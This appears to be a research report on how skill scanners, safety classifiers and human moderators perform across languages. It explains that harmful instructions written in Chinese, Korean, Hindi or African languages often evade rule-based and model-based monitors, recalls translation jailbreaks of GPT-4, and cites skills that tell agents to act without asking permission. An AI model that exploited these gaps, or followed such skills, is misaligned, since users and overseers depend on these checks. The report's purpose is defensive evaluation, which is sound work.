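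Version 2.9.4 gives high-impact findings a minimum score, which should make it harder for a serious English finding to be rated "safe". The change is sensible, but it has no effect when the rules find nothing, so it may widen the difference in score between a harmful sentence that the rules recognise and a translation they miss.

### Evidence from other scanners

In 2026, the security company Adversa AI found that every tested rule set that had caught a malicious instruction in English missed it in translation. Adversa had switched off the scanners' optional model stages, so the result applies only to the rules.

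*A Finger on the Scale* (2026) tested six detectors on skills with an openly planted instruction, once in a programming task and once in a shopping task where the user's request was in Chinese. STARS, a rule-based detector, escalated the programming case for further review but allowed the shopping case, which scored zero on the part of its score that measures suspicious triggers. The paper notes that STARS's patterns mostly match English and calls the result inconclusive, possibly a miss caused by language. That caution seems right, because the two cases differed in subject as well as language. Cisco's scanner flagged both cases, so the planted instruction in the shopping task was detectable.

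Neither source gives a rate for skills, but there is one for chatbots. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) tested defences for tutoring chatbots and found that 25.1% of English attacks got through, compared with 73.5% of attacks in Brazilian Portuguese. About a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no corresponding rule. The rules were only the first layer of the defence, so they may not account for the whole gap, and an attack in a chat differs from a long skill file with commands and web addresses. I would therefore not

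 expect the same numbers for skills, but a gap of 48 points is large enough to take seriously. The paper recommends separate pattern libraries for each language and red-teaming by native speakers. Translating a skill into English before scanning it would be another option.

### What the model stage can recover

A language model can catch sentences that the rules missed only if it analyses the skill itself. NVIDIA's *Tier 1*, the documentation for a larger testing tool that includes SkillSpector, describes two options. In the first, a model reviews each finding from the rules and downgrades likely false alarms, so it does not catch a Korean sentence that no rule matched. In the second, a model analyses the skill's security and can add its own findings.

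SkillSpector's own model stage does both jobs. When GreenNode turned it on for chef-assistant, the number of findings rose from 6 to 18 and the score from 93 to 100. The new findings came from separate analyses of the developer's intent, security problems and "quality policy". Chef-assistant is written in English, but the same process could in principle find a Chinese sentence that the rules had missed.

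Some audit pages show that the model can read Chinese. On ClawHub's page for *Openclaw Skills Setup Cn*, SkillSpector quotes Chinese phrases meaning "install skills", "update skills" and "manage skills", and warns that they are generic enough to activate the skill in unrelated conversations. On the page for another skill, which looks up new Chinese skills on request, SkillSpector warns that the skill also tells the agent to set up recurring messages. NVIDIA's guide assigns vague triggers and mismatches between description and behaviour to the model stage. These pages show only what SkillSpector found, so we can't use them to measure its sensitivity in Chinese.

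The model also has to be running, and users may switch it off to save time, work offline or avoid sending confidential files to another company. Those who leave it on can choose from several large hosted models or run a small one on their own computer, so the same version of SkillSpector may handle Korean well for one user and badly for another.

A missing model is easy to overlook. When GreenNode scanned a harmless test skill without setting up access to a model, three analyses that relied on the model failed. The score was still 0 and the recommendation was still "safe", although a separate block on whether the inspection was complete recorded the failures. That block would probably not reveal a language problem, because the inspection would look complete even if an English rule ran on Korean text and matched nothing.

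### Findings about the language itself

The audit page for Skill Finder Cn also shows the opposite error. Two of its five findings are low-severity "Natural-Language Policy Violations". One flags a script because its title and usage message are only in Chinese and users can't choose another language. The other flags the "CN" label and Chinese branding because the skill doesn't explain whether its language is optional or meant for a particular region. Yet the overview on the same page describes a straightforward Chinese-language helper with no destructive behaviour.

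These findings come from SkillSpector, very probably from its model stage. The Skill Finder Cn page doesn't name the scanner beside each finding, but ClawHub lists a finding of the same type for the skill *Skill Explorer* under SkillSpector's name. That was SkillSpector's only finding on the skill, and it concerned a single Chinese label, meaning "to learn", in otherwise English documentation. GreenNode's account includes "quality policy" among the model's analyses, and NVIDIA's guide gives "subtle policy issues" as a use for the model.

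There is no published count of these findings. ClawHub's *Skill Sentinel* page has another low-severity one, and its *Release Note Localizer* page has a medium-severity one for a skill that works with Chinese and English. But SkillSpector reported no language violation for the Chinese setup guide or the skill that looks up Chinese skills, so Chinese text evidently doesn't always trigger the finding.

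A skill's use of English can also draw comment. The overview in ClawHub's *Language Learning Tutor* warns users that the tutor explains things in English by default, but this is useful advice about a language tutor, and the overview still calls the skill safe to install. If SkillSpector treated every script with English-only messages as a policy violation, it would have to flag a large part of the catalogue. Running it on the same harmless skills in English and Chinese would show whether it applies the policy evenly.

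The finding can be useful to people who can't read Chinese, because they can't check what a Chinese skill is about to do and may want to know that before installing it. But a label naming the skill's language would give them the same information without listing it as a security problem. The warning has little value for Chinese speakers, who are the most likely users.

### Whether a language finding changes the verdict

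On ClawHub, a language finding probably makes little difference by itself. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advisory and say they do not block installation on their own. ClawHub's overview of Skill Finder Cn treats Chinese as a feature and recommends the skill to people who want a Chinese-language skill finder.

A single low-severity finding about language hardly makes a skill stand out. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 skills on ClawHub and found that 91.4% had at least one finding of low severity or above, and about half had a high-risk finding.

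The effect on the score is also small. By the formula in version 2.8.1, the two language findings on Skill Finder Cn would add roughly 7 points. The other three would add about 22 if they all came from SkillSpector, so the skill would be in the "caution" range with or without the language findings. But the same two findings would move a Chinese skill that already had 15 points from "safe" to "caution". This matters more to people who run SkillSpector themselves, since they don't have ClawScan to put the result in context.

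The two errors can occur in the same skill. The earlier example had two harmful instructions, with 90% confidence for each finding in English. If the instructions were in Chinese, the rules and the model might both miss them, and the model might add the same two language findings as for Skill Finder Cn.

| Skill | Points for content | Points for language | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | 45 | 0 | Caution |
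| Harmful, in Chinese | 0 | About 7 | Safe |
| Harmless, in English | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Harmless, in Chinese | 0 | About 7 | Safe |

The scanner flags the harmful Chinese skill more for its language than for its content, and the resulting report looks just like the harmless skill's. The extra findings don't make up for the missed instructions, because they don't show which Chinese skill is dangerous.

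They could also hide the problem in statistics. For example, a scanner might check 100 skills in English and 100 in Chinese, with 10 harmful skills in each set. In English, it flags 8 of the harmful skills and 9 of the harmless ones. In Chinese, it flags only 4 of the harmful skills but 13 of the harmless ones, some because of their language. The scanner flags 17 skills in each language, so comparing flag rates would hide both the additional harmful skills it missed in Chinese and the additional false alarms.

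## Language models and safety classifiers as reviewers across languages

If a scanner's rules miss a harmful sentence in Korean, a model that understands Korean may still catch it. The model could be a general reviewer like ClawHub's or a safety classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The best models of both types seem to do nearly as well in Chinese, Korean or French as in English. Some do clearly worse in Hindi and Thai, and most do much worse in African languages such as Ewe. But these results come from short requests, replies and conversations, and no published study seems to report accuracy by language for whole skills.

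### How a model reaches a verdict

A model reviewer works from written instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reports that Cisco's *Skill-scanner* gives a language model the skill and a prompt that asks for security findings, each with a threat category, a severity rating and an explanation. In Tencent's A.I.G, an agent collects context about the project, audits the code against the behaviour that SKILL.md describes, and then reviews its own candidate findings. Another reviewer, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, so how well it handles Korean presumably depends on which model runs the user's agent.

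Developers train a safety classifier on many texts labelled safe or unsafe, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. HaloGuard 2.0, a small open classifier that checks a chatbot's replies, estimates after each token the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. The English version flags a reply if the estimate is at least 97.5% after one token or at least 70% after each of two consecutive tokens (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*).

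*SkillScreen* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills. It scores a skill's text before anyone uses the skill and sends high-scoring skills to a person. The checks that ClawHub listed in November didn't include such a classifier. Still, researchers have tested safety classifiers in far more languages than they have tested model reviewers, so most of the evidence about what goes wrong comes from tests of classifiers.

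### Where language enters

Both kinds of reviewer start as language models trained on huge amounts of text, much of it English. A model trained on very little Ewe may not understand an Ewe sentence, and telling it what to look for won't fix that.

A classifier can also understand a language and still misjudge text written in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the paper on an earlier classifier for users' requests, suggests that a classifier can do well in English and poorly in other languages because it was never trained to tell harmful text from similar harmless text in those languages. For example, its training data may contrast explanations of a poison with recipes for one in English, but not in Korean.

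Labelled examples in more languages seem to help classifiers. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier covering English and ten Indic languages had an average F1 on chatbot replies of 0.884 in the Indic languages and 0.894 in English. But a classifier may not need examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) found that its larger model beat most other classifiers in French, Italian and Portuguese, although none of the three was in its training set. Its scores in low-resource languages absent from training were also close to those in the languages it had trained on.

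Tokenisation, the cutting of text into units, can also cause problems. Models often need more tokens for a sentence in Hindi or Amharic than for the same sentence in English. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3* accepts at most about 8,000 tokens, so if a skill took 6,000 tokens in English and 9,000 in Hindi, only the English version would fit. Even trivial changes to the tokens can affect a verdict. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) added a space at the end of users' requests and removed double spaces, which changed 4.5% of the verdicts given by TS-Guard, a classifier that checks agents' actions.

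Many of the examples in other languages are translations that keep the label of the English original. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* states that people wrote all of their prompts in English and that Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. If a translation turns a threat into a harmless sentence, the label is wrong, and the classifier is either trained on the error or marked down in testing for a correct answer.

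Poor machine translation is a serious problem for safety tests in some languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, used Google Translate to build a safety test in African languages and then scored the translations automatically. The Igbo translations of the safety rules scored 43% on average, and the team kept only 98 of 388 Igbo test items. It dropped Tumbuka because almost nothing in that language was usable. Without this filtering, the test results would have reflected translation quality as much as the classifier's performance.

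The language of the rules can also affect the verdict. Some classifiers have fixed categories of harm, while others apply a policy that the user supplies, much as a language model reviewer follows its prompt. A marketplace could therefore write the policy or prompt for reviewing a Korean skill in either English or Korean, and the verdicts might differ.

### Results in 17 languages

The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has some of the most detailed published results by language. Lenin and colleagues tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages and combines translated English material with natural multilingual conversations. About one reply in six was unsafe.

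| Language | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.4% | 95.3% | 0.871 |
| Ten other European languages | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.855 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 92.5% | 94.0% | 0.831 |
| Arabic | 92.6% | 93.8% | 0.827 |
| Thai | 88.0% | 90.0% | 0.739 |
| Hindi | 77.8% | 87.2% | 0.642 |

For most of these languages, the gap is small. Spanish scored higher than English, with an F1 of 0.884, and Korean reached 0.825. The classifier did much worse in Hindi, where the published rates imply that it missed about 63 unsafe replies, compared with 13 in English, and raised about 182 false alarms, compared with 67. Nearly half of its Hindi warnings were wrong, so a moderator would have good reason to ignore them.

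The Hindi result is surprising because the training data also covered 17 languages, apparently the same ones. Some Hindi examples were evidently not enough. IndicGuard did much better in Indic languages, so the weakness probably comes from the examples or the underlying model rather than from Hindi itself. However, the two classifiers were tested differently, so comparing their scores can't establish the cause.

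HaloGuard's scores may also be slightly inflated, because Lenin and colleagues used its earlier failures on PolyGuardPrompts as starting points for new training examples. Between the first and final versions, missed unsafe replies fell from 1,531 to 360 across all languages. Much of that improvement is probably real, but the classifier may do worse on a test that didn't guide its training.

### How other classifiers compare

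Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compared ten classifiers, including their own. The table gives F1 for four of them on users' requests.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.914 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.335 | 0.418 |
| Shieldstral | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.779 | 0.555 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.831 | 0.770 |
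| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.785 |

WildGuard and Shieldstral tie for the best English score but would be poor choices for Indonesian. Choosing a classifier by its English results could easily mean getting one that fails in other languages. WildGuard dates from 2024, and the much smaller gaps in the last two rows show how much newer classifiers have improved.

Comparisons between classifiers within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns, because the columns do not all use the same test data. Calvi and colleagues pooled PolyGuardPrompts with RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, but PolyGuardPrompts has no Indonesian, so the Indonesian scores come only from RTP-LX. This probably explains why Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.966 on Indonesian replies but only 0.874 on English ones, even though it scored lower in Indonesian than in English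 on requests.

Older classifiers often missed harmful requests even when most of their warnings were correct. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta released in 2024, caught 58% of harmful requests on PolyGuardPrompts and only 29% on RTP-LX. About 95% of its warnings were correct on both benchmarks, so a marketplace that checked only the warnings would have thought the classifier was working well.

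Early research on chatbots suggested the same. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger recount. A 2024 study found more unsafe answers in languages with less training text. These studies measured what chatbots would do rather than how well a reviewer could spot harm, and tested models that are now two or three years old.

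### African languages and the language of the rules

The gap is still large in many African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues started with questions designed to provoke harmful answers, written in English by doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts from six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot either followed or broke the rules, and everything was translated into African languages with Google Translate. Ten languages remained after filtering, and native speakers of four of them checked 20 translations each.

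The team then asked 15 models whether each conversation broke the rules. Five of them scored as follows (F1).

| Model | All in English | English rules, African conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.984 | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.985 | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.973 | 0.849 | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.520 |
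| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.637 | 0.303 | 0.418 |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, general models used as reviewers, both had near-perfect scores in English but did worse in other languages. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, so a marketplace with English review instructions would probably gain little by translating them into each skill's language. Using a larger model isn't a dependable solution either, because the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language.

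Error rates also varied widely among the African languages. With English rules, the models misjudged 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of Ewe ones. With everything translated, the error rate was highest in Nyanja, at 44%, but the Nyanja test had only 39 items. Part of the overall drop may come from different test items, because the English test included conversations that the filter had removed from the African-language tests. Translation errors probably account for some of it too. But a fall of 15 points or more in a model as capable as DeepSeek 3.1 is hard to attribute to those problems alone.

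The models in this study are about a year old or older, and newer ones may do better. None had been trained on rules and conversations of this kind in African languages, so such training could improve their performance.

### Text that nobody translated

Translated tests can miss the way people actually write in a language. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models generate requests and replies directly in each of 13 language settings, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Turkish, instead of translating them. They based the items on local AI regulations and guidelines. Some requests break a rule openly, while harder ones hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language.

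Most classifiers did badly. Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 0.85 on the requests in PolyGuardPrompts, 0.61 on BabelSafe's simple requests and 0.08 on its disguised ones, where it found only 4% of the harmful requests. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule along with each request, had an F1 of 0.84 on the disguised requests.

These results don't establish that native text caused the whole drop, because BabelSafe also uses unfamiliar rules and deliberately hides the harm, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the other classifiers' scores by language. They do report them for their own classifier, BabelGuard-7B, which they trained on similar requests in all 13 settings. On disguised requests, it scored 0.92 in English, 0.91 in Korean and 0.90 in both Chinese and Arabic. Suitable training can almost eliminate the gap with English, at least for languages with plenty of text.

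Scores were sometimes similar across languages but low. On replies, the hardest items, BabelGuard-7B had an F1 of 0.66 in English and 0.63 in Korean, and it found only 49% of the unsafe replies overall. People also had trouble judging replies. Individual annotators, working in their first or primary language, agreed with the dataset's labels on 72.6% of them.

Some classifiers also do worse on text that mixes languages, which matters because a Korean skill is likely to include English commands and technical terms. Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful English prompts with versions in nine other languages, and on CSRT, which has 315 items that switch between languages. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.80 on MultiJail and 0.63 on CSRT, and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 0.77 and 0.56. PolyGuard-Qwen did slightly better on CSRT, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.78 on MultiJail.

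### Whether general models judge consistently

There is less evidence about general models as reviewers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how language models grade the same material in several languages. Their judgements were inconsistent across languages and poor in low-resource ones. Larger models and models with multilingual training were no more consistent than the others.

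How consistently a model judges safety across languages can also depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six model judges on English conversations and their translations into five languages. The judges' verdicts were more consistent across languages for violence than for the study's misuse category. According to the paper, high agreement can also be misleading. If 95 of 100 items are unsafe, a judge that calls everything unsafe will be right 95% of the time and agree perfectly across languages, even if it can't understand the text.

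Some researchers don't check their LLM judges separately in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that relied on evidence of GPT-4's reliability in English, and another that pooled its results for two languages. People testing a skill scanner could easily make the same omission.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied the setting closest to agent skills. They took 1,220 steps from recorded agent tasks, such as making a bank transfer or sending a message, and used 19 guards to classify each step as safe or unsafe. They then translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic, so any change in the verdict beyond random variation must come from the translation.

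Small models changed their verdicts the most. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the share of changed verdicts, after subtracting the effect of the spacing changes, rose from 1.5% in French to 4.4% in Amharic. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and about 47% in Amharic. Several mid-sized models instead blocked more safe steps. The problem can also be much bigger for a particular task than on average. For one request to recommend a hotel in Paris, the Turkish translation raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

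The strongest models' results barely changed across languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 97.7% of unsafe steps in English and in all five translations, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in the three languages tested. But Gemini gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so its stability may show only that it didn't need the translated text. A model reviewing a harmful Korean skill has to judge the Korean text itself.

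Some guards were also more likely to change their verdict when the agent had restated the request in English, perhaps because the two versions seemed inconsistent. If the same happens in skill review, an English summary above a Korean body could cause false alarms even when the two match.

### The languages that makers list

Makers' lists of supported languages are not a good guide to accuracy in each language. NVIDIA's page for Nemotron 3 Content Safety, released in March 2026, lists English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai. The page reports an F1 of 0.80 for requests and 0.73 for replies on PolyGuardPrompts, but doesn't break down either figure by language. Either average could hide a weakness in Hindi as large as HaloGuard's.

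NVIDIA has since marked its hosted version of the model as deprecated, and its pages list different languages for the successor. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* lists twelve, adding Dutch, Italian and Korean, while another NVIDIA page for the same model lists the original nine. A developer who wanted to check Korean skills could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model was suitable, depending on which page they read.

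In Calvi and colleagues' test, Nemotron 3.5 had an F1 of 0.844 on Korean requests, not far below its 0.887 in English. Its score in Russian was 0.867, though Russian is on neither list. Hindi and Thai are on both lists, but Calvi and colleagues grouped them with other languages and gave no separate score for either. The model may handle them well, but a buyer can't confirm that from this test.

### From short texts to skills

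Skills differ from all this test material in ways that could make review harder, most obviously in length. Suppose a marketplace cut each skill into ten passages, ran the multilingual HaloGuard on each, and flagged any skill with a passage the classifier rated unsafe. If the classifier's errors were independent and as common as on PolyGuardPrompts, the marketplace would wrongly flag 38% of safe English skills and 75% of safe Hindi ones. Errors within a skill are probably related, so the real figures would be lower, but an error rate that is tolerable on short replies could still be a serious problem on whole skills. The marketplace could require stronger evidence before flagging a skill, but it would then miss more harmful ones.

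A reviewer that reads the whole skill at once avoids this problem, provided the skill fits in the model's context window. *Context Matters* (2026) used a script with a language model to extract the relevant information first, because the full contents of skills were too long for the reviewing model. Even a reviewer with good Korean would miss a Korean sentence if such a script failed to extract it.

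HaloGuard 2.0 judges a reply in light of the user's request, whereas a skill is a set of instructions with no particular request attached. Its scope excludes tool calls and retrieved documents unless the text appears in a reply. It was also trained only on single-language examples, so it has had little preparation for Korean prose with shell commands in the middle. Its poor Hindi score is a reason to test skill reviewers in Hindi, but it isn't an estimate of how many harmful Hindi skills they would miss.

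There is also direct evidence that a strong reviewer can cope with another language. ClawHub's model reviewer understood the Chinese line in Tencent's AIG Scanner and flagged harmful instructions in a Chinese medical skill. As of July, it used GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than the small classifiers that did worst in these tests.

These catches make it very unlikely that ClawHub's reviewer can't detect harmful Chinese text at all, but they don't show how much it misses. Its gap between English and Chinese is probably small, judging by the results for strong models on short texts, and the same may well be true of Korean. There is much less reason to be confident about Ewe or Nyanja, or about a small model that someone runs on a laptop to check skills privately.

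A reviewer model's results depend on what it is asked, even if it reads every language equally well. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looked for instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent to act without asking permission. The best configuration of the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners had an F1 of 0.36. GPT-5.4, the same model the scanners used, scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it their own specific questions. Poor results on non-English skills could also be due to a badly chosen question rather than the language.

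Fixed categories can have the same effect in a safety classifier. On Calvi and colleagues' test of text about health risks, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0 and PolyGuard-Qwen had 0.194. Nemotron 3.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which can follow a policy written for the task, scored 0.971 and 0.982. PolyGuard-Qwen is among the better classifiers in Chinese and Korean, but a marketplace that chose it for that reason could still let through dangerous health advice in those languages.

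## Human moderators and user reports by language

Even with automated review, people still judge cases that depend on context, handle users' reports and appeals, and correct the software's mistakes. Most of this work requires someone who can read the language. Marketplaces publish little about the people who review skills, so the best evidence comes from social platforms. EU law requires the largest of these to publish moderator numbers by language. Their staffing is very uneven across languages, and X has almost no moderators for some widely used ones.

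### What people add

Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) suggests which decisions fall to people rather than software. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of the spam that Facebook removed in the EU, but only 15% of the bullying and harassment and 11% of the violence and incitement. Spam is often easy to recognise because spammers post the same thing thousands of times. A threat is harder to recognise because it can look like a joke to anyone who doesn't know the slang or the local background.

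User reports also need a moderator who can understand them. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, a moderator checks a report of illegal content against X's rules and then against local law, and can pass a difficult case to specialists, some of whom know the language. But a moderator who misreads a threat in Polish as harmless may not pass it on.

Appeals correct many decisions, but they help little if the second reviewer understands the post no better than the first. Facebook users in the EU filed about 2.25 million appeals against the removal of posts and similar content in those six months, and Facebook restored about 786,000 items, or roughly one for every three appeals. Users also filed about 1.94 million appeals against decisions to leave up content they had reported, and Facebook then removed about 190,000 items.

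Moderators also improve the software. Meta's reviewers label each violation with the policy it breaks, and Meta trains its automated systems on those labels. X has people check a sample of results item by item before launching a new automated rule. A language with only one or two reviewers will produce few labels, so the software's mistakes in that language will probably last longer.

### Moderators and error rates by language

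The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to report on their moderation twice a year. The reports must give the number of moderators and the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language.

The newest reports cover the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, Meta had about 5,900 moderators for the EU, down from about 7,700 in March, and TikTok had 3,738, compared with the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. These articles give only totals, but Meta's report for the first half of 2025 has a full breakdown by language. In the table below, the reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the user counts cover only Facebook, in countries where the language is the main one spoken. The last column shows the share of Facebook's automated content removals that Meta later reversed.

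| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Reviewers per million users | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 310 | Not comparable | Not comparable | 10.7% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 17.1 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9.4 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 84 | 12.6 million | 6.7 | 6.0% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 5.2 | 16.2% |
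| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 20.9 | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 2.7 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | Unknown | 24.7% |

Meta reversed a smaller share of removals in 12 official languages than in English, and a larger share in the other 11. There is no clear link between reversal rates and staffing either. German had over three times as many reviewers per user as Danish, but a slightly higher reversal rate.

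However, the reversal rate is a poor measure of error. Meta acknowledges that some reversed removals weren't mistakes and that some mistakes are never reversed. Irish had no reviewers, yet its rate was 6.3%, among the lowest. The software may rarely make mistakes in Irish, or perhaps nobody at Meta could recognise them. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the software failed to remove.

Platforms have recently had to publish better measures. For the second half of 2025, the EU introduced a standard format that requires accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for all 24 official EU languages. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' first reports. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, but X covered only 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country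 instead, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn.

Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. All three figures can be correct because harmful posts are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and the software flags 26 of them and one harmless post. It makes only 25 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.75%, which rounds to 100%, even though it misses nearly half of the harmful posts. A marketplace that published only its accuracy for each language could hide a serious gap in the same way.

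Some of the recall figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, so it may have calculated the two differently. X reported 98.65%. A platform can count a harmful post as missed only if someone eventually recognises it as harmful, so recall may appear highest in languages that nobody on the staff reads.

### Why raw counts mislead

Figures for comparison with other platforms come from older reports. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* gives figures for TikTok and YouTube in late 2024. X's figures come from one of its own reports, which covers April to September and counts each person once, by primary language.

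| Language | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |
| German | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| French | 509 | 276 | 67 |
| Spanish | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| Italian | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Polish | 146 | 230 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 38 | 22 | 1 |

X reported only one moderator for Italian, but most comparisons between these columns are unreliable because platforms differ in how they count people who know several languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

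Some moderators listed under an EU language spend much of their time on posts from outside the EU. Spanish and Portuguese account for 5,199 of the 7,932 reviewers (66%) in Meta's 2025 table because those teams also cover the rest of the world. The table is therefore not evidence that Portugal, with 7.8 million Facebook users, gets sixteen times as much attention as Poland.

The counts by language also leave out people who review images and other material that needs no translation. Meta had about 4,600 such reviewers worldwide in 2025, and YouTube had 5,747 in late 2024. Someone who knows no Maltese may therefore review a Maltese user's photograph well, but is little help with a Maltese sentence or a skill that consists mainly of Maltese prose.

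Moderator numbers are more informative when compared with the amount of content in each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* made this comparison using 375 million tweets and about 26,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos. It used software to identify the languages and native speakers' labels to correct its estimates. For staffing, it averaged the figures platforms published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although Italian posts were 78 times as common as Bulgarian ones. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 7.5% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content. About 16 million EU users of X lived in countries whose national language had no moderators.

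YouTube, however, had more moderators per unit of content for most EU languages than for English. The main exceptions were Spanish and Portuguese. The low figures on X therefore reflect the company's priorities more than any unavoidable cost of working in many languages.

Even a fair allocation of moderators may be too small to make much difference. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that the moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 could have reviewed about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only 1% in Spanish. Fast moderation would have prevented about a quarter of people's exposure to hate on average across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

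### Field research in four languages

The DSA figures provide little information about languages spoken mainly outside Europe. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. CDT (2025) interviewed social media users and digital rights advocates in the regions where people speak these languages, as well as language activists and representatives of technology companies.

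Maghrebi Arabic is a group of North African dialects with about 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). CDT's research director summarised the findings of its report *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) in an announcement (Thakur, in *New CDT research report*). Users found the reporting tools ineffective, so they organised many people to report the same post. They also changed how they wrote sensitive words to avoid automated removal, because they feared political censorship.

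Both habits make moderation harder. When users report in groups, the number of reports partly measures how well organised those users are, and a harmful post with only one report is easier to overlook. Changed spellings can also confuse software trained on ordinary text. Thakur adds that the software was already less accurate because it had too little training data in the dialects and the teams that built it were not diverse enough.

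*Think Outside the Data* (2025) looked at the same four languages from the developers' side, through interviews with 22 AI experts, some of whom worked for local start-ups or for companies that supply moderation tools. The paper notes that moderation errors are typically high in these languages, although millions of people speak them. Neither project provides an error rate to compare with Meta's, because interviews can explain why a system fails but not how often.

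In 2024, X dropped its moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, and the European Commission asked it to explain a cut of almost 20% in its moderation team. An X representative quoted by Euronews (2024) said that the company had hired more staff to disrupt threats and that automated tools were more effective than people. X's later report lists one person for each of the four languages, mostly as a secondary language. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024, but added more staff who weren't assigned to any language.

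### Reports and appeals on ClawHub

ClawHub doesn't appear to have published how many people review skills, which languages they read, or how many reports and appeals they handle. The same seems true of other marketplaces, though this is less certain. The EU's Digital Services Act is unlikely to lead to such figures soon, because it requires only very large platforms to report figures by language.

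OpenClaw's *Content Rights Requests* states that ClawHub staff manually review copyright complaints. According to ClawHub's documents, staff also manually review disputes over who may use a name, and they can remove a single version of a skill or restore a skill that the checks wrongly hid.

User reports are a weak safeguard for skills in smaller languages. Few ClawHub users leave even a star or a comment, and a Korean skill may have only a handful of users who could spot a bad instruction. X has a similar problem with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. A note needs approval from people with differing views, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters even if they hold a good range of views.

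The grounds for reporting are another obstacle. OpenClaw asks users to report only unsafe content, for example malicious listings, misleading metadata and suspicious installation instructions. A Hindi speaker who finds a wrong drug dose in an otherwise legitimate skill may see that none of these examples clearly fits. The examples don't prevent staff from acting on such a report, but staff might need a Hindi speaker to confirm the mistake.

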